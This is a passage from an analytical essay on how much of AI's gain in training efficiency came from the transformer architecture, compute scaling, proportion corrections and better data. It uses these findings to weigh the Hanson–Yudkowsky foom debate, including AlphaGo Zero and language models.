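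The higher rates are hard to reconcile with how little architectures have changed. As Ho pointed out for Epoch AI, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Yet their designs are very similar. If the tenfold rate is right, either most of the gain came from something other than design, such as better data, or a few design changes produced most of it.

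### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tested for the gain by training a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and then replacing one component at a time with its older equivalent, a kind of experiment called an ablation. They measured how much more compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, and they tried several learning rates so that a poorly chosen one would not distort the comparison.

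| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer's main calculation | Normalizing after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary positions | Wave-shaped position signals | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GeLU, which has no gate | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

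None of these gains reaches a factor of 2, and they were generally smaller than the inventors of the methods had reported. The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to build a 2017-style transformer. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer should have been 3.55 times as efficient as this version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. From an LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9.

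Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T because nothing around it fits. Replacing one part of a modern transformer likewise does more damage than the part's share of the original improvement. If the parts had been redundant, removing any one of them would have done little harm, and the separate gains would have multiplied to less than the total. So the parts depend on one another, much as Hanson says that useful innovations depend on supporting ones. But at this size, all the refinements together were equivalent to only a third more compute.

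A gain of 7.9 is also nowhere near 22,000. Something else must account for the difference, if the 22,000 is real.

### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They fitted a scaling law to the best results of each design at each level of compute:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

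2017-style transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the refinements since 2017 help a large model about as much as a small one. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. Ten times the compute removes about 14 percent of an LSTM's loss above the floor, compared with about 19 percent for a 2017-style transformer.

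This makes the transformer a scale-dependent gain. If we set the first two formulas equal and solve for the LSTM's compute, we find that to match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor of about

0.000077 · C^0.328.

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the transformer's advantage (10^0.328 ≈ 2.1). With no change in architecture, the advantage grows from a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP to about 1,300 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the leading budget of 2023.

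### Kaplan's proportions and Chinchilla's

Gundlach and colleagues divide that 1,300 between the transformer and the later correction of a mistake in how developers trained it. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on size. By their rule, a hundred times as much compute should go to a model about 29 times larger, trained on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that size and text should grow about equally, so the same increase in compute should make each about ten times larger. They trained a model this way and named it Chinchilla.

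Later researchers traced the mistake to details of Kaplan's experiments, including using small models and not counting all of their parameters. The mistake did little harm at first. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes, and I use it below to calculate the waste alongside the transformer's advantage.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Advantage of a well-proportioned transformer over an LSTM | Gain from correcting Kaplan's proportions |
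|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 29 | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 130 | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 600 | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 2,700 | 7.3 |

The two rules work equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so nobody could have noticed the mistake at that scale. Correcting it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 compute budget.

The correction was a valuable idea, but not an architectural one. Hoffmann's team measured the best ratio of parameters to training text more accurately. A Chinchilla-style model can have the same kinds of layers, the same attention and the same training method as a Kaplan-style one, and differ only in its amounts of parameters and text.

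### Dividing up the gain

The rest of the calculation is a factor of 2.6 for refinements that help equally at all scales. Gundlach and colleagues measured about 1.3 of this themselves, in the comparison of old and modern transformers. The other factor of 2 is their estimate, from other people's papers, of what mixture of experts contributes. Multiplying everything gives

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

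The factors multiply, so logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit among them. The transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,400, or 72 percent.

| Step | Factor | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's proportions | 352 | 72% |
| Correcting the proportions | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller refinements | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two steps together account for 88 percent, but they don't correspond exactly to architecture, because mixture of experts is also an architectural change. Counting it with the transformer raises architecture's share to about 81 percent. Even that is arguably low, because the LSTMs in these experiments already had good proportions, so the factor of 352 comes from comparing a well-proportioned LSTM with a badly proportioned transformer. If both designs had good proportions, the transformer alone would account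 for the full factor of 1,300.

Mixture of experts may also have contributed more than a factor of 2. Forethought cites one study that estimates its gain at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20-fold at 10²⁰, and both find that the gain grows with compute. A factor of 7 would raise the total from 3,400 to about 12,000. There is also practical evidence of large savings. Epoch AI reported in a separate article that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. This comparison can't isolate the effect of mixture of experts, because DeepSeek also used compressed attention and lower-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek's most important innovations worked best at large scale.

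On this evidence, most of the gain in training efficiency came from new architectures, and most of that came from one, the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's share at 20 percent, which was probably far too low because they had no way to account for a gain that grew.

### Progress against what?

If developers had only made the transformer bigger after 2017, without improving it, methods would still seem to have progressed rapidly when compared with an LSTM. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that compute budgets double every six months, which is a fourfold increase each year. At that rate, by the formula above, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 58 percent a year (4^0.328 ≈ 1.58). A comparison with the original transformer would show no progress in methods.

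Gundlach and colleagues found something very similar with a realistic sequence of models. As compute grows, the training efficiency of modern mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but by 0 percent relative to ordinary transformers, because their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. A yearly rate of progress therefore means little unless we know which older method it is measured against and how much compute the models used.

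Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of the paper to estimate the difference this makes. From 2017 to 2025, the compute needed for a given result halved about every 7 months if compute budgets grew as they actually did, but only about every 13 months if they stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the one-time switch to the transformer.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay doubts that this explains the trend Ho and colleagues found. The commenter argues that their data after 2018 includes many transformers trained at different times with different amounts of compute, so if later ones were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the fit should have shown that progress had stopped. This is right in principle, but newer models were nearly always larger, so the data can't separate the effect of being newer from the effect of being larger very well. Ho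 and colleagues tried formulas in which the scaling exponents improved over time, and these predicted the results almost as well as the one they chose.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues ran all their final experiments in three days on eight chips. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the factor of 352 depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The fits are very tight, but over that distance a small error in slope produces a large error in the factor. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, and the curves still agreed with the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860, respectively, instead of 3,400. The transformer would remain the largest contributor in both cases. At the low end, it would account for about 63 percent of the gain if the other two factors stayed the same.

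Comparisons at intermediate scales suggest that the extrapolation somewhat overstates the gain. At 2017 levels of compute, it implies a gain of about 91 from the transformer. Hernandez and Brown's figure is lower, at 61, even though it also includes three years of other improvements that their older translation program lacked. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, where their own fit implies about 130. Both estimates still exceed the 7.9 measured in the smallest models, so I am much more confident that the gain grows with scale than I am about its size at 10²² FLOP.

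The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because it had only one layer at every size, whereas the transformers got deeper as they got wider. One layer did beat two at the largest and smallest sizes Gundlach and colleagues tried, but this might not hold for a model a thousand times larger. They based the LSTM on a well-regarded recipe from 2017 and tuned its learning rate as they did the transformer's. They also removed dropout, which is meant to prevent overfitting and is unhelpful when text is plentiful, and this improved the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But they left out more recent recurrent designs, such as xLSTM. They therefore measured the transformer's advantage over the LSTM of 2017, and nobody knows how well LSTMs would scale today if the field had worked on them for eight more years.

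The estimated advantage also depends on the compute budget chosen. According to Epoch AI, the paper's figure for the leading budget comes from a trend line through notable models. GPT-3 used about 24 times that much compute in 2020. At GPT-3's compute, the same formulas would give a well-proportioned transformer an advantage over an LSTM of about 4,000 times, rather than 1,300.

The figure of 3,400 is within a factor of seven of 22,000, but this is weak support because an estimate with an uncertainty range from 190 to 17 million would agree with almost anything. Both estimates are also limited to how well a model predicts text. Ho and colleagues warn that tests on short passages may understate the transformer's advantage with long ones. Byrnes lists several later inventions for handling long texts, such as latent attention, that he thinks are very important but can't quantify. A coauthor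 of the paper replied that these, like newer optimizers and reinforcement learning, came after the period the paper covers.

Post-training is the most serious omission for anyone interested in what AI systems can do now. An August 2025 article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* concluded that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks, with an estimated gain of roughly tenfold. Teaching a model to reason doesn't require a new pattern of arithmetic inside the network, so it isn't architecture in the narrow sense, but it might be in Hanson's broader sense, which includes how a system learns. Epoch AI also noted in February 2026 that models had improved a great deal over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with a theory based on scale.

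Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, provides a rough check on progress since the transformer. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold reduction. Byrnes guesses that improvements in the core learning method account for only a factor of 5, and that cheaper hardware, better-optimized code and better data account for the rest. A fivefold improvement over seven years is about 26 percent a year. His guess is consistent with the experiments, which also suggest that the refinements since 2017 have been modest.

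### One architecture, and the compute to use it

The gain was concentrated in one design change, which fits Yudkowsky's view much better than Hanson's. Hanson expected general design to matter little and to improve in small steps. By Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, that one change made training 352 times as efficient, while four of the best-known refinements that followed were together equivalent to a third more compute.

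Gains inside AI companies may be less concentrated in a few large improvements. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds improvements, often small (about 1.2-fold), sometimes medium (2-fold) and occasionally very large (10-fold). About 13 small improvements equal one very large one. If companies find more than 13 small ones for each very large one, the small ones contribute more in total, as Hanson would expect. Amodei guessed that progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. For example, when a company adds chips, it may lose efficiency because the chips have to communicate, then restore it with clever programming. Counting both the gain from programming and the full power of the extra chips would count the same gain twice.

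This supports Hanson's emphasis on hardware more than his view of design. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and it grew to hundreds-fold only because developers used vastly more compute for training. A lone team in a basement with the same insight as Google would have got a small fraction of the benefit. Because such a gain looks smaller in small experiments, a lack of compute can delay its discovery as well as its use.

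It is less clear whether this kind of insight would give its owner a lasting lead. If Google had kept the transformer secret, and its rivals had kept enlarging their LSTMs at the same pace, Google's advantage would have grown every year without another discovery. But the same growth in scale would have made the transformer easier for rivals to discover. Forethought points out that by 2026 even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, perhaps by 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, so a rival that tried one wouldn't need much skill to notice its promise.

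Byrnes sees a different risk in the small size of the later refinements. He takes it as a sign that once researchers know what they are trying to do, they quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. He expects a future kind of AI that is not a language model and needs little compute. If its inventors also got near the limit quickly, they could go from a first working version to a very capable one before anyone else caught up. The transformer's history supports the first part of this argument better than the second. Researchers got most of the core design right early, but its largest gains took years because they required more compute than was available at first.

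## How much of the gain came from better data?

Gundlach and colleagues compared model designs, but developers have also changed their training data. A large gain from better text might support Hanson's emphasis on content, even though one idea accounted for most of the gain from architecture.

### Old and new recipes, old and new text

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of data and model recipes. A recipe includes the architecture, optimizer, initial parameter values and learning-rate schedule. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text collections range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion word fragments from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which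 draws on far more of the web and was filtered with a classifier to keep the pages most likely to improve a model.

The researchers trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. They compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed collection of text would have favored models trained on similar text. They then calculated how much less compute the newer methods needed to match the older ones.

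| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | About 15 | 1.57 |

The separate gains from text and recipe multiply to about 44, and text accounts for about two thirds of that on a logarithmic scale (ln 12.0 / ln 44.4 ≈ 0.66). But the combined gain is only about 15. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, a developer who already had the 2025 text would have saved only about another fifth of the compute by adopting the 2025 recipe (15 / 12 = a factor of 1.25). The error bars are wide enough that the true factor could easily be 1 or 2.

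Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a simple formula:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the text

The formula explained 88 percent of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. It assumes that a recipe that adds three points with one collection of text adds three points with every other, so no recipe's gain depends on the kind of text. The other 12 percent comes from luck, because each combination was trained only once, and from any effect the text does have on a recipe's gain.

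This is weaker evidence that text and recipes contribute independently than it looks. If text made most of the difference, the formula could fit the results well without describing the recipes' effects accurately. For example, if text explained 75 percent of the variance and recipes 13 percent, the unexplained 12 percent would be nearly as large as the recipes' share. Also, adding points is equivalent to multiplying compute savings only if each doubling of compute adds the same number of points at every scale. The gap between 15 and 44 suggests that it doesn't, or that the two improvements overlap.

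### Small models and multiple-choice tests

The results also depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile dataset combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings. Models trained on it did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because patents and code do little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They might have done better than the OpenWebText models on a programming test.

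GPT-3 used about 31,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs, and they suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so junk crowds out useful material, whereas a large one can absorb almost everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a huge budget would have to train on the same pages dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Some changes to the recipes may help only at larger scales. Both effects would make the experiment overstate how much text matters in the largest models. But most of the collections come from the same archive of web pages, so the experiment misses any gains from synthetic data (text that a model writes for training) and from work that companies commission from experts.

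GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch from LSTMs, by far the largest architectural gain. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. That switch made an enormous difference, and since then better public text has helped more than better public recipes, at least in small models.

Private recipes may be better than public ones. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. That figure doesn't separate data from design.

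### Insights that make more compute usable

Patel and Han's most important caveat is that saving compute may not have been the main benefit of the newer recipes. As models and computer clusters grow, parameter updates can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become impractically slow. Much research on models has gone into removing these obstacles. Better normalization and starting values keep training stable, while mixtures of experts and more efficient forms of attention reduce the work. FlashAttention speeds up attention by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory. It barely changes the number of operations, so its benefit hardly shows up in a measure based on FLOP.

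Suppose an old design trains well up to 10²¹ FLOP and fails beyond that, while a new design trains well up to 10²⁴. Where both work, they are equally efficient, so the compute-equivalent gain is exactly 1. At larger budgets the gain has no finite value, because no amount of compute would let the old design match the new one's performance. The insight doesn't help a laboratory with 10²¹ FLOP, but it lets a laboratory with 10²⁴ use a thousand times as much compute as the old design allowed.

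Patel and Han's factor of 3.7 may therefore greatly understate what researchers achieved by improving models. But an insight of this kind, like the transformer, is most useful to whoever has the most hardware, and a small laboratory might never encounter the problem it solves.

### How much "algorithmic progress" is really data?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed a similar experiment and bet that data would matter more than algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he argued that forecasters divide AI progress into compute and everything else, then misleadingly call the rest algorithmic. He pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Qwen3 trained on more data, but he thought the main reason was that its data was much closer to what the benchmarks test. He also estimated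 that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of about a billion dollars, mostly from large AI labs.

This is suggestive, but Qwen3 and Llama 2 differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, and spending shows what companies value, not how much they gain. Millidge said he was relying on experience and had no detailed evidence. Patel and Han's experiment is better support for his claim. Byrnes's breakdown of the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 is also better support, though weaker than the experiment. He guessed that better data contributed a factor of 8. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, while its modern equivalent was trained on carefully selected educational pages.

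Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks Millidge's strongest point concerns synthetic data and distillation. DistilBERT, an early small model trained on the output of the language model BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. Because BERT had to be trained first, the two models together took 103 percent of BERT's compute, and the result was slightly worse than BERT. The gain looks like about 33-fold only if we leave out BERT's training.

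Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so part of the measured progress comes from leaving out the large model's compute. Ho notes that distillation lets developers reach an existing level of ability with less compute, but doesn't give the leading developer a higher one. It mostly helps teams that are behind, if they can get the leader's output. That makes a lead like the one Yudkowsky imagined harder to keep.

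Ho still isn't sure that data can explain the fastest estimates of progress. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and found very rapid progress anyway.

Better data also can't account for much of the gains Ho's and Gundlach's teams estimated, because both teams measured loss. Byrnes argues that better training text lowers the loss on a fixed collection of text only slightly, even when it greatly improves benchmark scores. In the discussion of a linkpost of *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, one of Gundlach's coauthors said no one should conclude from their results that better data had "made all the difference". Most of the gain from data comes on top of the gain they calculated.

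Other readers questioned the distinction between data and algorithms. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that synthetic data is an algorithmic improvement, since a better algorithm produces it. When a program generates its own practice material by playing against itself, the data is part of the learning method. Another commenter pointed out that a program selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu, a popular educational collection. These objections are reasonable, but the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky depends more on whether an improvement helps with many subjects or only one.

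Private data can also be mistaken for a private algorithm. A third commenter noted that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and suggested that DeepMind had better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training text included about 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly 20 times as much as the others had. Nobody in the discussion could settle the matter, but if Byrnes is right, the content of its training data can also give one company a large lead, as long as others can't get that data.

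### Is training data what Hanson meant by content?

So far, language models fit Hanson's prediction in *Debating Yudkowsky* that content and computing power would matter far more than general design. Even the best architecture contains no knowledge without training data. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model listed 18 authors for data, more than for architecture, although author counts show only where the effort went.

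However, Patel and Han's factor of 12 came from choosing better pages, so it doesn't measure the importance of content. Their collections mostly select different pages from the same archive, so they added little to the human knowledge available. A classifier that recognizes useful pages isn't an architectural insight, but it is a general technique that can help with chemistry as well as history.

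The material that companies buy from doctors, scientists and other specialists is much closer to what Hanson had in mind. It comes from many contributors, and each contribution usually covers a single field. Millidge compares this work to the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers tried to turn specialists' knowledge into rules, as Lenat's staff did for Cyc. Now the specialists supply examples, and the model learns from them. One reply to the linkpost imagined a very Hansonian route to powerful AI, in which companies repeatedly find skills that AI lacks and build training material for each, and AI can do most jobs within about a decade.

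Millidge was more pessimistic. He thought a system that needed so much tailored data must still lack the core learning ability of a true general intelligence. He compared recent models to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth. Such a child does far better on the exam than an equally bright child without the coaching, but is no better at learning. If he is right, benchmark scores overstate how general the progress has been.

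Yudkowsky expected AI to draw on human knowledge. At Jane Street, according to the transcript in his book with Hanson, he described an AI built on a few key insights that would very quickly absorb information from the internet. Language models do learn from the internet without anyone entering facts by hand, which supports his view that a general architecture can acquire content in many fields. But he imagined an AI that could already understand what it read, whereas language models gained most of their abilities by training on the text. That training also took vast amounts of compute, and rival companies could download much of the same text.

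### Automating the work on data

Progress that comes from data could still accelerate suddenly, even though people can't produce centuries of new writing in a week. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could have found many of the past improvements by trial and error. An AI could train small models on different selections of text, test them, and keep the selection that worked best. A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could finish one of Patel and Han's largest runs in about seven hours. The AI would still need larger experiments, since a filter that helps a small model may harm a large one.

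Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that improving data will become harder once AI surpasses the best human experts. Developers can now filter out poor text or pay for expert demonstrations, but neither method can supply work better than anything people have produced. A superhuman AI would have to make better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the solution. Forethought thinks this is possible, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Forethought would be surprised if limits on data more than doubled the length of a software-driven intelligence explosion.

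Models would also need new training data to understand a new architecture. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written a huge number of explanations, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist, and models trained on human writing might be worse at improving the new design than the old one. Forethought suggests that AI could generate the missing examples, which would take time and compute. A project that kept its discovery secret would have to generate them all itself.

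## Whose expectations did AlphaGo Zero and language models bear out?

In some subjects, an AI can learn very quickly using only training data it generates itself. AlphaGo Zero, which Google's DeepMind laboratory announced in October 2017, learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Yudkowsky took its success as evidence for his side of the debate, and later said much the same about large language models.

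### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. One of its neural networks, first trained to predict human players' moves, suggested moves, and another estimated who would win. A search program used both to look ahead.

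AlphaGo Zero was simpler than AlphaGo. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that their team stopped training on human games, removed some hand-designed descriptions of the board, and merged AlphaGo's two networks into one. They also removed the fast, random games that earlier programs played from a position to evaluate it.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the new program learned:

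1. The network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability p, and predicts the result as a number v between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).
2. The search program uses these numbers to explore 1,600 lines of play, and works out better probabilities, π, for the moves.
3. The program chooses a move using π and continues to the end of the game. The result, z, is +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. This brings v closer to the real result and p closer to π.
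5. The better network guides the next round of searches.

Looking ahead usually finds stronger moves than the network's first guess, so the network can keep improving by learning to imitate those moves. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0.

In those three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten games a day. If a game lasts about 200 moves and each move took the stated 0.4 seconds, about 1,500 games must have been running at once. Training the network took 64 graphics chips, in addition to whatever hardware generated the games. Yudkowsky emphasized that AlphaGo Zero used only four of Google's AI chips, but that is the number it used to play its matches.

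### The exchange about Go

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky understood Hanson to believe that accumulated human knowledge would prevent AI from improving rapidly in many fields at once. Yet AlphaGo Zero was trained without centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. Yudkowsky also thought Hanson's view implied that a single laboratory shouldn't have been able to pull far ahead, because adapting AI to a new field would require components from many companies. Computers had gone from losing to professionals to playing far better than them in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky said he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

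He conceded that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practice without limit. But he pointed out that people had the same closed system and took centuries to learn to play Go well.

DeepMind's comparisons support his view of architecture more than his view of human knowledge. The comparisons are in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

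| Program | Design | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Old | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | New | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | New | No | 5,185 |

About three quarters of the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero had already appeared in AlphaGo Master, which still used human games and hand-designed features. Removing the human games and features may explain the rest, though differences in training time or network size could also have contributed. So human knowledge was unnecessary, but it hadn't limited the program's strength very much.

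Silver and colleagues also trained old and new network designs on the same games. Adding residual connections raised the rating by over 600 points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. Progress in board games isn't always so concentrated. According to a reader of Hanson's blog, the program that won a long-standing challenge in the game Arimaa gained about 400 points in its last year of development. Two changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35 each, and the rest came from many smaller changes.

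Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs. A computer sorts lists far faster than anyone can, and linear regression makes better predictions from a table of numbers than a person would. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool, and he had never said that none were left to find. He claimed that broad abilities require complicated combinations of many tools, in which no single design matters much. He allowed that if a few simple tools eventually proved sufficient, the team that found the last one might foom. He didn't expect this, but he admitted that neither view was easy to refute.

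Hanson was right that one board game is weak evidence about the whole economy. But earlier Go programs had relied on a complicated mix of hand-built parts, and AlphaGo Zero made most of them unnecessary with one learning method. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used the same method to master chess and the Japanese game shogi as well, though it had to learn each game separately and couldn't apply its knowledge of one to another.

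DeepMind's lead is also weaker evidence for a foom than it looks. Some readers of the exchange noted that few companies were competing to build Go programs, which made it easier for a rich newcomer to jump ahead. AlphaGo Zero's simplicity also made it easy to copy. Volunteers soon started an open-source version called Leela Zero, and in 2018 Facebook released another that beat professional players.

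Hanson thought the best evidence would be how complex the strongest broad systems turned out to be. In 2017 the human brain was the only clear example of such a system. A reader who leaned toward Hanson said he would move toward Yudkowsky if AI systems kept gaining abilities over the long run without becoming more complex.

### Language models and the desktop computer

By that test, language models are good evidence for Yudkowsky. The largest open models of 2026 have much the same design as GPT-2 but can do far more. A single model can write programs, translate and answer questions about medicine. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalized more widely than he had argued for in the debate, and that Hanson hadn't thought something like GPT-3 should exist.

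*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous 1a3orn, looked for this prediction in the debate and didn't find it. Yudkowsky had said that a human-level AI could learn many different jobs, but a machine that can do so need not be simple. Language models therefore fit his general outlook better than they fit any forecast he had written down.

Hanson can also point out that only the design is simple. The trained model contains billions of parameters, and no one has found a short description of what they do. He expected this mass of detail, but he thought people would assemble it piece by piece, and instead a general learning method produced it.

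Yudkowsky's expectations about hardware held up much worse. In a comment on Hanson's *Whither Manufacturing?* (2008), he guessed that someone could build a roughly human-level mind on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, and that a superintelligent designer could manage with less. He thought evolution had designed the brain badly, partly because neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. He called the hardware guess "a very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it.

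Yudkowsky was arguing against the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had tried to date the arrival of AI by calculating when computers would match the brain's processing power. Yudkowsky's later *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives Moravec's estimate as 10¹³ operations per second, which implied strong AI by about 2010. Moravec predicted the hardware well, but the AI didn't arrive on time. This supports Yudkowsky's point that powerful computers aren't enough by themselves, though it doesn't show that a desktop would have been enough with better ideas.

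A single graphics chip of 2008 would have needed about 50,000 years to train GPT-3, but a commenter on 1a3orn's essay pointed out that running a finished model takes far less computation. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each word fragment, which the same chip could perform in less than a tenth of a second. At four bits per parameter, the model would take up 3.5 gigabytes. A good desktop of 2008 could hold that, though moving the parameters to and from the graphics chip would have slowed it down a lot. Small models have improved greatly since 2023, so Yudkowsky's guess is less absurd for a finished mind than for one that has to learn. But small models distilled from large ones still depend on the huge computers used to train the large ones.

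Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how quickly simple systems improved with more compute. He concluded that if scale alone can take AI to human level or somewhat beyond, the world might have such systems for a while before any foom begins, which brings him closer to Hanson. He still attributed the reliance on compute to the limitations of researchers rather than to a basic fact about computer science. That claim is hard to test, because only finding a better design could confirm it, and researchers could fail to find one for decades without refuting it.

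### Scoring the debate

For each prediction, 1a3orn asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened. Hanson came out a little ahead overall, and 1a3orn thought a reasonable person could judge the result as anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

| Yudkowsky's side of the question | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyc was not a promising approach | Yudkowsky was right |
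| AI would arrive before emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky was right, but neither man was confident |
| AIs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned | Hanson was right |
| Improvements to one AI project would not help others much | Hanson was right |
| Algorithms would matter much more than compute | Hanson was right |
| Human knowledge would matter little next to architecture | Unclear, perhaps slightly favoring Hanson |
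| Progress would come from a few large insights | Depends on the interpretation, but leans toward Hanson |

Hanson was most clearly right about whether improvements spread. In 2008, Yudkowsky saw researchers using many incompatible designs, and he expected this incompatibility to keep an AI's improvements to itself from spreading to other AIs. Hanson replied that most new technologies start with many designs and then converge on a standard one, which makes improvements easier to share. AI later converged on neural networks and then largely on transformers, so an improvement to the transformer can now help with speech, images and text.

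AlphaGo Zero's residual connections came from Microsoft's work on image recognition less than two years earlier, and they improved its play by 600 Elo points. This shows both that a good architectural idea can be very general, as Yudkowsky thought, and that one team's idea can quickly help another, as Hanson thought. Yudkowsky acknowledged that DeepMind had borrowed the idea, and suggested that its advantage might lie in its chips or in knowing how to use existing ideas.

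The evidence that AIs can exchange what they have learned is weaker. 1a3orn notes that developers can average the parameters of two image generators and get a sensible combination, but this works when both are modified versions of the same model. Yudkowsky was talking about AIs that had formed their concepts independently. Networks trained from different random starting points can store the same concept in different places, so averaging them usually produces nonsense. Developers can still transfer skills through distillation. Hanson derived his predictions that AIs would exchange what they had learned and that improvements would spread from the same expectation, that designs would converge, so counting them as separate wins overstates his success.

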